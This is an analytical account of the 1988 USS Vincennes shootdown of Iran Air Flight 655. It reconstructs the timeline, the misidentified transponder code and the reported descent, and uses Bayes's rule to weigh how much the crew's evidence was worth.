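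It also gave Rogers direct access to the adviser on duty, who on 3 July was a fully qualified air-warfare coordinator and, in Rogers's opinion, his best officer in air defence. Rogers did not usually read aircraft data from his own console, because he thought trained operators did it better, so he needed someone beside him who could turn their reports into a recommendation.

When the adviser took his new seat, the coordinator's job, one level below him, went to an officer whom Crist described as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training. Fogarty judged the air-defence watch to be experienced and qualified except in that position. Reports still passed through two officers before reaching the captain, but the officer closest to the operators was now the one least equipped to question them. Crist concluded that the change had in effect removed a double check on what the operators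 reported.

The crew practised the new arrangement at Subic Bay and again with a carrier group in the Gulf of Oman from 21 to 24 May. Crist accepted that, after those drills, Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen how it would fail. This is fair, but the drills were a limited test. When nearly every approaching aircraft in an exercise is an attacker, a crew does well by passing reports upwards quickly. The harm from checking those reports poorly appears only when some of the aircraft are innocent and a report about one of them is wrong.

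### The odds at 10:17 in the morning

A simple count suggests that the crew should have expected an airliner. Fogarty's list for Bandar Abbas on 3 July shows ten airline departures, and Iranian F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there since 25 June. On those figures, an unidentified aircraft leaving the airfield was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. Statisticians call this starting frequency a base rate, and it gives the "odds before" in Bayes's rule.

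Iran Air had probably planned six take-offs, not ten. The list has ten destinations but only six flight numbers, because several flights went on to a second or third city. More importantly, Flight 655 was the only one of the six due before noon.

The F-14s, by contrast, often flew in the morning. Three of their eight patrols, including those on 1 and 2 July, began at 0700Z, or 10:30 a.m. in Iran. Flight 655 took off at 10:17. Anyone watching the airfield over the previous two days would have expected an F-14 around that time.

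The table gives the odds for several ways of counting. The last two rows cover take-offs within half an hour of 10:17, on the assumption that Flight 655 was certain to leave during that hour.

| What is counted | Airliners | Iranian military flights | Odds for an airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day, by destination | 10 | 1 F-14 patrol | 10 to 1 |
| Whole day, by flight number | 6 | 1 F-14 patrol | 6 to 1 |
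| Whole day, adding other fighter patrols at the rate of early June | 6 | about 2.8 patrols | about 2 to 1 |
| The hour around 10:17, using all eight days of F-14 patrols | 1 | 3 patrols in 8 days | 8 to 3 |
| The hour around 10:17, using only 1 and 2 July | 1 | 1 patrol a day | even |

The one-hour window is arbitrary, eight days is a small sample, and the times may refer to the patrols rather than to take-off, in which case the F-14s took off a little earlier. Even with these uncertainties, the odds do not return to ten to one.

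Crowe counted the delay against the aircraft, writing that it was 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure. His point has some merit, because an aircraft that left on time would have matched the timetable. But airliners often run late, and an overdue flight may well be the next to take off. The ship's radar detected Flight 655 over the runway, so in principle the crew could have noticed that no aircraft had left at 9:50, but they had just gone to battle stations then, after the report of shots at their helicopter.

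The starting odds determine how much evidence it takes to reverse them. Suppose the crew received a report ten times as likely to come from an F-14 as from an airliner (an invented figure). If they started at ten to one for an airliner, they should have ended at even odds. If they started at eight to three for an airliner, they should have thought an F-14 nearly four times as likely. A single report of a military transponder code could therefore reasonably have changed their minds, provided that the code really came from this aircraft.

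Correctly identifying an aircraft as an F-14 would not have settled whether to fire. None of the eight F-14 patrols had made a confirmed attack on a ship. An attack was more likely during a gunfight than on an ordinary day, so this estimate assumes that one in five F-14s taking off during such a fight would attack. If the odds were eight to three that the next aircraft was an airliner rather than an F-14, the chance that it was an attacking F-14 was about one in 18. At even odds, it would be one in ten.

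This excuses the crew for taking the possibility of an F-14 seriously from the first minute, but not for treating the aircraft's identity as settled. It also weakens the criticism that they ignored an overwhelming likelihood that the aircraft was civilian. An F-14 was not the more likely explanation at take-off on any of these counts, so the case for firing had to rest on what the crew observed during the flight and whether they interpreted it correctly.

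### What 150 challenges could not show

The crews' own experience led them towards a different estimate. Of the 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. If the challenged aircraft were a representative sample of those over the Gulf, Iranian military aircraft would have outnumbered airliners by more than 60 to one.

Ships normally challenged aircraft whose flight pattern looked potentially hostile or whose intentions were unclear, Dotterway writes, so the challenges were not a random sample of air traffic. One control centre recorded at least 1,775 commercial flights a week in July. At that rate, nearly 8,000 would have passed in a month, and ships challenged about one in 4,000 of them. They challenged F-14s seven times in roughly the last two weeks of the period, during which Iran flew eight known F-14 patrols from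 Bandar Abbas. The destroyer USS Spruance, on patrol at the eastern entrance to the strait, issued more challenges than any other ship, so the total also over-represents the traffic there.

Of the aircraft that crews found suspicious enough to challenge, 83 per cent were Iranian military aircraft. A captain might use that figure to judge an aircraft he had challenged, and it would be a fair guide if crews had picked out unidentified aircraft by the same standard each time. But if they had often recognised an aircraft as military before calling it, the percentage measures how well they recognised military aircraft and is of little use in judging the ones they could not identify. On 3 July, moreover, the Vincennes was in a gunfight beneath the airway that Flight 655 was using, and would challenge almost any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas in that direction.

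Rogers's crew could not have seen the finished statistics, which cover the period up to the day before the shootdown. They would have learned the pattern from their own work and from listening to other ships. Few of them can have learned from that experience how an airline pilot behaves when a warship calls him.

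## The gunboat fight and the seven minutes of Flight 655, 3 July 1988

The task force staff had told the crew of the Vincennes to expect Revolutionary Guard attacks on merchant ships, and the battle of 18 April had shown that Iranian fighters might join a fight between ships. On 3 July the crew encountered Iranian gunboats and believed that a fighter was approaching as well.

### The fight with the boats

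At about 0330Z, three hours before Flight 655 took off, the crew of the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, their crews manning machine guns and rocket launchers. The frigate's crew soon counted 13 boats, which were splitting into three groups. At 0411Z they heard the boats questioning merchant ships by radio and heard five to seven explosions to the north. No merchant ship asked for help. The officer directing the force's surface fighting, aboard a destroyer anchored in Bahrain, moved the frigate south and sent the Vincennes north to investigate, with its helicopter flying ahead.

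The helicopter's crew were eight to ten miles north of the Montgomery when they reported at 0615Z that boats had fired on them. Sailors on the frigate's bridge had just heard five detonations from that direction. Rogers sent his crew to battle stations and headed north at high speed. Fogarty's report from the U.S. Department of Defense puts the call to battle stations at 0613Z, two minutes before the helicopter report that presumably prompted it, so the times for this part of the morning are approximate.

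At 0618Z the cruiser's crew saw two groups of boats seven or eight miles away. The surface commander put the Montgomery under Rogers's orders. The boats came within about four miles of the Vincennes, and at 0639Z Rogers asked the surface commander and Rear Admiral Less for permission to fire. Less asked the crew to verify that the boats were not leaving, and the crew replied that they were approaching. The surface commander gave permission at 0641Z, and the Vincennes opened fire at 0643Z.

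Rogers told the inquiry that he had been ready to break off, and changed his mind only when the boats began to close. He feared a massed high-speed attack in which the boats would rake his ship's superstructure with gunfire and rockets. Less gave three reasons for agreeing: the boats were the ones that had fired on the helicopter, they were not leaving, and they were closing. Less got all of this information from the Vincennes. The distance may have been shrinking partly because both American ships had come north at speed.

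The boats shot back. Sailors on both ships reported small-arms fire, and Rogers said that shrapnel or spent bullets had hit his starboard bow. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which later became part of the dispute over the verdict.

At 0649Z the crew reported one group of boats inbound on a bearing of 027 degrees, roughly north-north-east, and fired on it with the after gun. Flight 655 was then approaching on a bearing of 025 degrees. Crowe wrote that the flight "logically appeared" to be connected with the fight, and the similar bearings must have strengthened that impression.

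A minute later a round stuck in the forward gun. To keep the after gun pointing at the most threatening boats, the tactical action officer had to turn the ship, using 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the combat information centre. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the order to turn to Rogers and places the report of an inbound F-14 at the same moment. Fogarty's timeline also puts the jam and the F-14 report in the same minute.

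The ships stopped firing at the boats at 0703Z, more than eight minutes after the missiles struck the airliner. By then the Vincennes had fired 72 rounds and the Montgomery 47. The Montgomery's crew reported one confirmed hit.

### From take-off to impact

Fogarty's staff reconstructed the flight from the cruiser's tapes, the logs and the crew's testimony. The table's positions come from the tapes or from radio warnings that matched them. Ranges are in nautical miles from the Vincennes. The investigators estimated some of the times, so events within the same minute may be out of order.

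| Time (Z) | True range, altitude and speed | Warnings to the aircraft | What Rogers heard | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 ft | None | Nothing, as far as the inquiry found | Fought the boats |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft, 232 knots | None | Nothing, as far as the inquiry found | Fought the boats |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft, 303 knots | One on the military frequency | Nothing, as far as the inquiry found | Fought the boats, with one group inbound |
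| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots | One on the civil frequency | An F-14 was inbound and not answering | Stayed with the boats as the forward gun jammed |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft, about 350 knots | One on each frequency | Less concurred; an officer called "possible COMAIR" | Had his adviser announce that he would fire at 20 miles; raised a hand to the officer |
| 0652 | 25 miles, 8,400 ft; then 20 miles, about 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Two military, one civil | His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles | Held fire; ordered the fire-control radar onto the aircraft |
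| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft; then 14 miles, 12,000 ft, 382 knots | One civil, from the USS Sides | The aircraft was descending and gaining speed | Decided to fire |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots; 8 miles, 13,500 ft at impact | One military | Further reports of descent | Turned the firing key at 0654:05 |

The first missile left the ship at 0654:22, when the aircraft was ten miles away, and hit it at 0654:43. Another missile followed one second behind.

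Rogers did not learn of the aircraft until almost three minutes after the radar picked it up, though his crew was already trying to identify it. One operator gave it the standard label "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable and, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, found that no flight was due. Some operators thought they heard a report of an F-14 within the first minute. At 0650Z the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 with a military transponder code, and from then on most of the people in the room treated the aircraft as a fighter. Both the code and the later reports of descent were mistaken, and investigators took weeks to work out why.

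During the same period the crew were dealing with an Iranian P-3, a maritime patrol plane about 60 miles to the west. They challenged it by radio, and its pilot replied that he was on a search mission and would stay clear. The air-warfare adviser later counted the P-3 as evidence of an attack, because it turned towards the ship and such a plane can pass a target's position to a fighter.

American ships sent Flight 655 nine warnings, but five went out on the military frequency, which an airliner could not receive. The Vincennes sent three of the four on the civil frequency, identifying the aircraft by its course and speed, along with a position or an altitude. The cruiser first asked the aircraft to remain clear, then asked it to turn due west, and finally warned of defensive measures without telling the pilot what to do. The Sides sent the fourth about half a minute before Rogers made his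 decision, when the aircraft was about 15 miles from the Vincennes. This warning included the aircraft's transponder code, which the pilot could have recognised at once as his own. An operator on the Vincennes was starting another warning on the civil frequency when he heard the missiles launch.

At 0651Z the ship addressed an "Iranian fighter" on the military frequency but told the same aircraft on the civil frequency that "your identity is not known". The civil call more accurately described what the crew had established.

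### "Possible COMAIR"

One officer questioned the identification. He saw the aircraft's altitude rising slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. Fogarty places the call at 0651Z, and the tapes show the aircraft at that height towards the end of that minute, so the call came about two minutes before Rogers decided to fire.

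A raised hand is an ordinary way for a captain directing a gunfight in a noisy room to acknowledge a report, but it did not give anyone a task. The officer had called out his conclusion, but nothing in the findings shows that he also told Rogers he had seen the aircraft climbing. Someone could easily have checked that observation on a console, and it would have given Rogers evidence against the later reports of descent. Crowe noted that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

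### Holding fire at 20 miles

The ship had announced that it would fire at 20 miles. When the aircraft reached that distance, at roughly 0652:45 based on the ranges in the tapes, the adviser asked to engage and Rogers refused. Crist attributes the refusal to a lack of "electronic warfare" correlation, meaning that the ship's receivers had not picked up any radar transmission that would identify the aircraft as a fighter.

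Rogers was right to see a gap in the evidence. The three American ships had detected neither an F-14's radar nor the weather radar that an Airbus carries. An F-14 pilot can fly with his radar off, which the crew called "cold nose", and Fogarty attributed the missing weather radar signal to the aircraft's position and the angle of its nose as it climbed. The lack of a signal was therefore consistent with both kinds of aircraft, and another minute without one would not have helped Rogers tell which it was.

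Waiting gave Rogers about 80 more seconds. In that time the ship sent more warnings, and he heard that the aircraft was descending. Nobody used the time to confirm its altitude or find out why one of his officers thought it was an airliner. Fogarty saw the delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious the consequences would be, and it is evidence against the view that he was eager to shoot at the first opportunity.

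Meanwhile the coordinator below the adviser was having trouble with his console. Rogers had ordered the fire-control radar onto the aircraft at about 20 miles, and a missile operator pressed the button requesting it more than 20 times. The requests failed because the coordinator had not completed the steps to authorise them. He kept pressing "assign" or "engage", and the console kept displaying a prompt to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. On this evidence, the ship probably did not illuminate the aircraft until just before launch, although the officers believed it already had. The coordinator was also responsible for supervising the air-defence operators, but he was occupied with his console during the last two minutes, when they were wrongly reporting that the aircraft was descending.

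### How long the captain had

The official figures for the time available measure different intervals. The longest is seven minutes and eight seconds, from the first radar detection to impact, which puts detection at about 0647:35. Crist wrote that seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers turned the firing key 38 seconds before impact, so the crew as a whole had about six and a half minutes to identify the aircraft.

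Fogarty estimates that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to engage. Crist rounds this to four minutes, and Crowe puts it at less than five. Counting back from the key turn by Fogarty's figure, Rogers first heard of the threat at about 0650:25, when the aircraft was some 34 miles away. For most of the time he had, he was busy with the boats, and his own console was set to follow them.

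The shortest time Crist gives is less than a minute, for Rogers's final decision as the aircraft neared ten miles. Crist places the aircraft nine miles away when Rogers decided, but according to the tapes, it was between 11 and 12 miles away when he turned the key. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* also gives 11 miles. Crowe gives 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire.

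Time pressure explains some of what went wrong better than the rest. Twenty or thirty seconds is very little time to question a report that an aircraft is diving at your ship. But the crew had been watching it climb for six minutes before that. Nearly half the available time had passed before anyone told the captain about the aircraft, and by then his subordinates had already concluded that it was an F-14. He still had enough time to ask how they had reached that conclusion, though the gunboat fight may have left him too little attention to do so.

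### Why ten miles

Rogers and his superiors treated ten miles as roughly the last safe distance at which to fire. One reason was that the ship's defensive missiles, he told the inquiry, were less likely to hit inside that range.

Rogers also needed room for a second attempt. The first took 38 seconds, including the 21 seconds the missiles were in flight, during which the aircraft covered two miles. If both missiles had missed and a second attempt had taken just as long, an attacker would have been about four miles away when the second pair arrived. If Rogers had turned the key at six miles instead of nearly 12, a second attempt on the same timing would have come too late.

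It is harder to justify the ten-mile line by the danger from the aircraft's own weapons. Crowe's argument that Rogers had to stay outside Maverick range fails at ten miles, because a fighter could launch a Maverick from 13. Elsewhere in the same endorsement, Crowe says Rogers was already within range of Iranian air-to-surface missiles when he decided to fire. A better argument, which Crowe does not make, is that a pilot had to keep the target in sight to use a Maverick, so the limited visibility that morning might have forced him to come within about ten miles before launching. The range of a bombing or suicide attack gave no reason to fire so early.

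The ten-mile line was therefore based mostly on what the cruiser needed to defend itself. If the aircraft was hostile, waiting past that point became more dangerous. Crossing the line did not show that an aircraft was hostile, because an airliner on its normal route would cross it too. Once Rogers had accepted the line as a deadline, he would treat an aircraft that nobody had identified as harmless by then like one that had shown it meant to attack.

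### The call to Bahrain

The only consultation with a superior took place at 0651Z. A minute earlier, the adviser had reported by radio that an Iranian F-14 was inbound and had ignored a warning. With the aircraft now 28 miles away, he said the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less concurred but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

Less explained his decision by citing the ship's identification of the aircraft as an F-14, the ship's report that it was inbound, and his own instruction to warn it. The first two reasons repeated what the ship had told him. The instruction was a sensible precaution, but the crew had already sent two warnings, and it added no information about what the aircraft was. Fogarty adds that Less trusted Rogers and the capabilities of Aegis. Less had reason to, but Aegis could not identify the aircraft, and he received a person's account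 of its display.

Bayes's rule shows how little his agreement could prove:

odds of an F-14 after Less agrees = odds before × (chance that he agrees if it is an F-14 ÷ chance that he agrees if it is an airliner reported as an F-14)

Less would have heard the same message whether the crew were right or wrong, so he would have been equally likely to agree. The fraction is therefore one, and his agreement does not change the odds that they were right. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate source would have led him to object to half of all mistaken reports and no correct ones. If the odds that the crew were right had been even before he spoke, his agreement would have raised them to two to one. More usefully, he would have stopped the crew half the time when they were wrong.

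A superior who relies on his subordinate's facts can still check the reasoning by asking whether the rules allow the proposed action, whether a milder one would do, and what the subordinate has not mentioned. Less made this kind of check when he ordered a warning first. It could not catch an error in the identification, and the report he received gave him little reason to suspect one, since the adviser had presented the F-14 identification as fact. The officer called "possible COMAIR" at about the same time, and Fogarty's timeline records no further exchange with Less about the aircraft before launch.

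Less's headquarters could have had better evidence. The cruiser's computers were sending the aircraft's altitude to other ships over the data link, and the figures rose from 8,500 feet to 13,000 before impact. With a usable live link, his staff would still have depended on the Vincennes's radar, but not on how its crew read and repeated the figures. The headquarters also had airline schedules and routes, but kept them in the operations office and had not plotted them in the room from which he was commanding. Someone there, away from the gunfight, could have looked for a Sunday morning flight from Bandar Abbas and found one half an hour overdue. That would not have proved anything, but it would have been a reason to ask whether the aircraft was that flight.

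At 0719Z the Vincennes mistakenly reported that it had shot down an F-14. A message from Less's command, timed at 0727Z, confirmed to his superiors that an Iranian F-14 had been destroyed, which added his authority to the mistake. A message timed at 1445Z, more than seven hours later, called the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and noted that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

### The same aircraft from the USS Sides

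The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, could have given a more independent opinion. It had its own radar and transponder equipment, and its crew was not in combat. At 0651Z the surface commander placed it under Rogers's tactical control. Fogarty's timeline does not show anyone on the Vincennes asking the Sides for its assessment of the aircraft.

The frigate's crew detected Flight 655 at about 0648Z, and their tactical action officer had a fire-control radar lock onto it as a precaution. Several of the crew watched it climb. At about 0653Z the frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat and turned his attention to the P-3. *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account on the Iran Chamber Society's Iranian history website, places this decision only seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles.

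Carlson based his judgement on how far away the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent, which presumably meant the earlier F-14 flights that had ended without an attack. The Vincennes had announced an F-14 on the radio circuit the two ships shared, and Carlson's reasons for leaving the aircraft alone applied even if it was one. The two captains disagreed about the aircraft's intent, which the rules of engagement left them to judge.

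Rogers could weigh three of the same considerations as Carlson, but he drew different conclusions from them. He thought an F-14 might carry Mavericks, he knew it could fly with its radar off, and the precedent he had in mind was 18 April. A captain could therefore mistakenly believe the aircraft was an F-14 and still see no need to fire.

But Carlson's situation was much easier. He was not in a gunfight, so he had less reason to think that Iran had sent an aircraft against him. The aircraft was also crossing his area instead of approaching his ship. It would have passed roughly 15 to 18 miles from the Sides, judging by the position and courses in the report, which is beyond the range of a Maverick. If he was wrong about its intent, another ship would probably be attacked instead of his.

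The geometry was worse for the Vincennes, though not as bad as the official account suggests. Fogarty says that the aircraft was closing on a constant bearing, as an object on a collision course does. That was true at first, but his own figures show the bearing moving from 025 degrees at 34 miles to 018 at 16 miles, 010 at ten miles and 001 at impact. On that path the aircraft would have passed about four miles west of the cruiser, allowing for rounding in the ranges and for the ship's own turns. An attacker could easily have hit the ship from that distance, so the shift in bearing would not have ruled out an attack. But the aircraft was no longer flying straight at the Vincennes when Rogers decided that it was attacking.

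Carlson later publicly criticised the cruiser as too aggressive (*Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, Los Angeles Times). On the day, his own ship, the Sides, also had trouble getting a correct report to its captain. One of his operators saw a civil code and a climbing altitude and thought the aircraft was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Another said that the two of them had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. A third described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson learned only after the shootdown that his specialists had identified the transponder correctly. The lapse did no harm on the Sides because he had already decided to hold fire for reasons that did not depend on the aircraft's identity.

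## How a climbing airliner was reported as a diving fighter

Two mistaken reports from his crew led Rogers to take an Airbus on its normal climb for an F-14. The crew told him that the aircraft was sending an Iranian fighter's military code, and later that it was descending. The first mistake has a fairly convincing technical explanation, but nobody has fully explained the second, which Crowe called "by far the most puzzling mistake".

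### A military code from the airfield

The Vincennes's crew received transponder replies in two ways. Aegis interrogated aircraft automatically, about once a minute, and stored each reply with the track of the aircraft that sent it. For Flight 655 it stored only the civil code. The identification supervisor also had a separate readout, which displayed any reply from a patch of airspace he selected with a setting called the range gate. The readout did not always match a reply to a track.

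When the supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left the runway, he put the range gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand. According to Fogarty's report, released by the U.S. Department of Defense, he kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. In that time the airliner flew roughly seven miles towards the ship. If a military transponder at the airfield replied, his readout would have shown its code as though the airliner had sent it.

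A ship more than 40 miles away would not normally pick up a transponder on the ground. But that morning the air over the sea formed ducts, layers that bend radio waves along the surface and carry them unusually far. A military electronic warfare centre in Texas used the ship's weather readings to estimate that one duct reached a height of about 485 feet. It concluded that the ducts would have greatly extended the range of the IFF equipment, and the Aegis tapes showed that the ship's radar was detecting objects at unusual distances.

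An F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 on the ground could therefore have sent code 1100 in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Nobody established which aircraft did. The timing is also slightly off, because the 90 seconds after take-off ended at about 0649Z and the supervisor announced the code in the next minute. Fogarty suggested that the crew might instead have misread code 11 in Mode I, which looks similar on a display. The C-130 that took off from Bandar Abbas that morning was sending that code. But it left as the missiles were launching, about four minutes too late to explain the announcement unless it had been transmitting on the ground.

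If the range-gate explanation is right, the code was almost no evidence of whether Flight 655 was a fighter. Several military aircraft were based at Bandar Abbas, so a military reply from the airfield was about as likely after an airliner had taken off as after a fighter had. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is therefore close to one, and the reply should barely change the odds that the aircraft was a fighter.

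After hearing the announcement, one man, the tactical information coordinator, checked it by interrogating the aircraft again, and he received only a Mode III reply. The military code did not reappear, which was a reason to doubt that it had come from this aircraft, although the reply did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The coordinator remained convinced that it was an F-14.

### How "F-14" spread through the room

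Some of the crew may have suspected a fighter before the code appeared. Several men, including the air-warfare adviser, believed the ship's signals intelligence room had reported F-14s in the first minute of the flight. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing "possible F-4". The operator in the signals room denied reporting an F-14. Fogarty thought the warning had probably come from that room, but Crist accepted the operator's denial and traced the identification to the supervisor's announcement.

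Within the same minute, an operator labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large displays, and the tactical information coordinator announced an F-14 over a radio circuit shared with other ships. Officers who had not seen the original reading now saw an identification that looked settled. The adviser later counted the lack of any contradicting message from the signals room as further evidence for the F-14 report. This was weak evidence, because he had no reason to think that the people there could recognise an airliner and would report it if they did.

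The supervisor checked the airline timetable, which could have slowed the misidentification, but he did not find Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this to the darkness of the room, the change of time zone between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

### The descent that the tapes do not show

Two separate altitude measurements showed Flight 655 climbing throughout the flight. The ship's radar measured it at 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. The last altitude reply from the airliner's transponder, received two seconds earlier, was 12,900 feet.

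The crew's radio warnings also described a climb, giving the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 0649Z, 7,000 at 0651Z, and then 9,000 and 10,000 at 0652Z. The men who read out these figures sat in the same room as those who later remembered a dive.

The Los Angeles Times article *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cited unnamed officials who said radars on both the Sides and the Elmer Montgomery had shown the aircraft level or climbing. Fogarty found that the Montgomery never detected it on radar, so the Sides was the only other ship known to have tracked its climb.

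Fogarty concluded that Rogers heard correct figures until about 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was some 15 miles away. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds later. According to the official account, the tactical information coordinator began announcing during those 20 seconds that the aircraft was descending. Crist describes the coordinator reporting that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up, and eventually yelling. Three other crew members supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the conclusion independently.

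Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship was recording does not include the internal voice circuit, so accounts of what people said about the descent rely on memory, and they conflict. The tactical information coordinator testified that he saw no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and that he reported a fall at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came just too late to affect the decision. Yet Rogers listed the descent among his reasons for firing, and Crowe placed the first report at between 15 and 12 miles, so somebody misremembered either the distances or the order of events.

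The altitudes that witnesses gave the inquiry were often wrong too, as the table shows.

| Witness | Remembered altitude | Recorded altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Air-warfare adviser | 9,800 ft at 38 to 40 miles | About 4,000 ft |
| Operator broadcasting on the military frequency | 12,000 ft at 25 miles | 8,400 ft |
| Combat systems coordinator | 10,300 ft at 22 miles | 9,200 ft |
| An air controller | 7,700 ft at 15 miles | About 11,000 ft |
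| Tactical information coordinator | 10,000 ft at 10 miles | 12,950 ft |
| Operator broadcasting on the military frequency | 7,800 ft at 10 miles | 12,950 ft |

The witnesses in the table remembered the aircraft as higher than it was when it was far away and lower than it was when it was close, so their combined figures describe a dive. The operator on the military frequency, who appears twice in the table, also recalled broadcasting speeds about 100 knots slower than those broadcast on the civil frequency. The recordings show that the speeds were almost the same, so he misremembered even numbers he had spoken himself.

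### Range read as altitude, and the falling wreck

Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator may have announced only the range, which his listeners mistook for altitude. The coordinator may instead have misread his console and swapped the two figures. During the last minute, the aircraft's range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers. At 12 miles, it was at 12,370 feet. An operator calling out "twelve, eleven, ten" as the range closed would have seemed to be describing a steady descent.

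The rate he reported also fits this mistake, because if someone reads each mile of range as 1,000 feet of altitude, an approaching aircraft appears to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator's memory of 10,000 feet at ten miles fits too. This is the simplest explanation for the final reports, but it does not account for everything. The operator on the military frequency thought the descent had begun between 25 and 20 miles out, and a missile operator remembered it at 20. Confusing range with altitude would not have produced the figures they remembered.

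The altitude of 7,800 feet probably has a different source. An air controller recalled recording it when the missile struck, with the aircraft six miles away. Fogarty found that altitude on the tapes 33 seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Other witnesses recalled the same figure from moments before the launch, and one recalled hearing it after the shot. A message from the ship later that day reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. The crew may have repeated a real reading of the falling wreck until several of them remembered it as part of the attack. This could explain some of the testimony, but it could not have caused anyone to report a descent before Rogers fired.

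### The reused track number

A later explanation is that someone looked up the track of a different aircraft. Flight 655 had been track 4474 for about a minute before its number changed to 4131, and HMS Manchester then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. The Naval History and Heritage Command states as fact that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. That was correct for the friendly aircraft, an American navy jet descending to its carrier.

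Dotterway reached a similar conclusion in her thesis. She used regression and correlation to compare the ranges, altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and found that the differences supported Rogers's argument that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. She thought that stress mattered less than the investigators had believed, and that the main failure was a lack of what engineers call negative feedback, a process that detects and corrects errors.

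The best evidence for this explanation is the speed. Flight 655's recorded speed never went much above 385 knots, but the identification supervisor remembered 445, and the ship's message gave the same figure. The operator on the civil frequency remembered 450. At 0652Z one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft on that track was 110 miles away to the south-east, flying at 448 knots. A confusion of range with altitude and a general tendency to expect an attack are both weaker explanations for so close a match.

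Fogarty found that no link crossover had occurred, by which he meant that two aircraft never shared the number 4131 on the data link during the engagement. His finding rules out one kind of computer error, but a person could still have asked about 4474 because he remembered the old number, even if the link was working correctly. The tapes cannot settle the matter because they do not record which buttons Rogers and his adviser pressed.

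The timing is a more serious objection. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, no later than about 0653:45Z. The tactical information coordinator supposedly began to report the descent after that, when anyone who called up the number would have found nothing. He also told the inquiry that he had noticed the change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The reused number is therefore a better explanation for the earlier impressions of a descent, at 20 to 25 miles, than for his reports at the end.

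Dotterway's statistics cannot remove this difficulty, because they depend on the same unreliable memories. The evidence is consistent with more than one mistake. Someone may have read out the friendly jet's figures at 0652Z, and this may have prepared others to hear the range calls a minute later as reports of a dive. The Naval History and Heritage Command overstates the evidence when it presents the exchange about 4474 as established, because no recording confirms it.

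### What the captain's reasons were worth

Rogers gave the inquiry 16 indicators that had led him to declare the aircraft hostile and fire, and his adviser added six. The table sorts the main ones by what they could show about Flight 655.

| Kind of indicator | Indicator | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| False | A Mode II code used by F-14s | It probably came from an aircraft at the airfield |
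| False | The aircraft was descending | It climbed until the missiles hit |
| False | It was turning into an attack position | It held a course of about 210 degrees for the last two minutes |
| True but weak | It did not answer warnings | An airliner might not hear them or know that they were meant for it |
| True but weak | It was three to four miles from the airway's centre | The airway was 20 miles wide |
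| True but weak | It was lower than most airliners over the Gulf | It had just taken off |
| True but weak | It was gaining speed | It went from about 350 to 380 knots, much like any climbing airliner |
| True but weak | It sent out no radar signals | The crew had detected neither a fighter's radar nor an airliner's |
| True but weak | It came from a military airfield | Airliners used the same airfield |
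| Prior expectation | F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, fighters had flown during the battle of 18 April, and intelligence had warned of a holiday attack | All this was equally true whichever aircraft took off |

Two of Rogers's remaining points were that nobody could see the aircraft and that his defensive missiles were less likely to hit a target within ten miles. Both concerned the danger of waiting, and neither helped identify the aircraft.

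The large display in front of the adviser made the airway look narrower than it was. The crew had drawn it as a single line, slightly west of the true centre. An officer judging by that line could easily conclude that an aircraft three miles to one side had left its route, although it was still more than six miles inside the airway's edge.

The aircraft's failure to answer nine warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile. Five of the warnings went out on the military frequency, where the task force had briefed its crews to expect no answer from either Iranians or airliners. Silence on the civil frequency was stronger evidence, since an airline pilot could have heard those calls. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. Fogarty also found it unclear which aircraft the warnings addressed.

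Suppose, with invented numbers, that an F-14 pilot would never answer and that an airline pilot who had just taken off would fail to answer half the time. Silence would then double the odds that the aircraft was an F-14. If the odds had started at eight to three for an airliner, they would fall to four to three, still favouring an airliner. Further calls add little evidence, because a pilot who is not listening to the first will probably miss the others.

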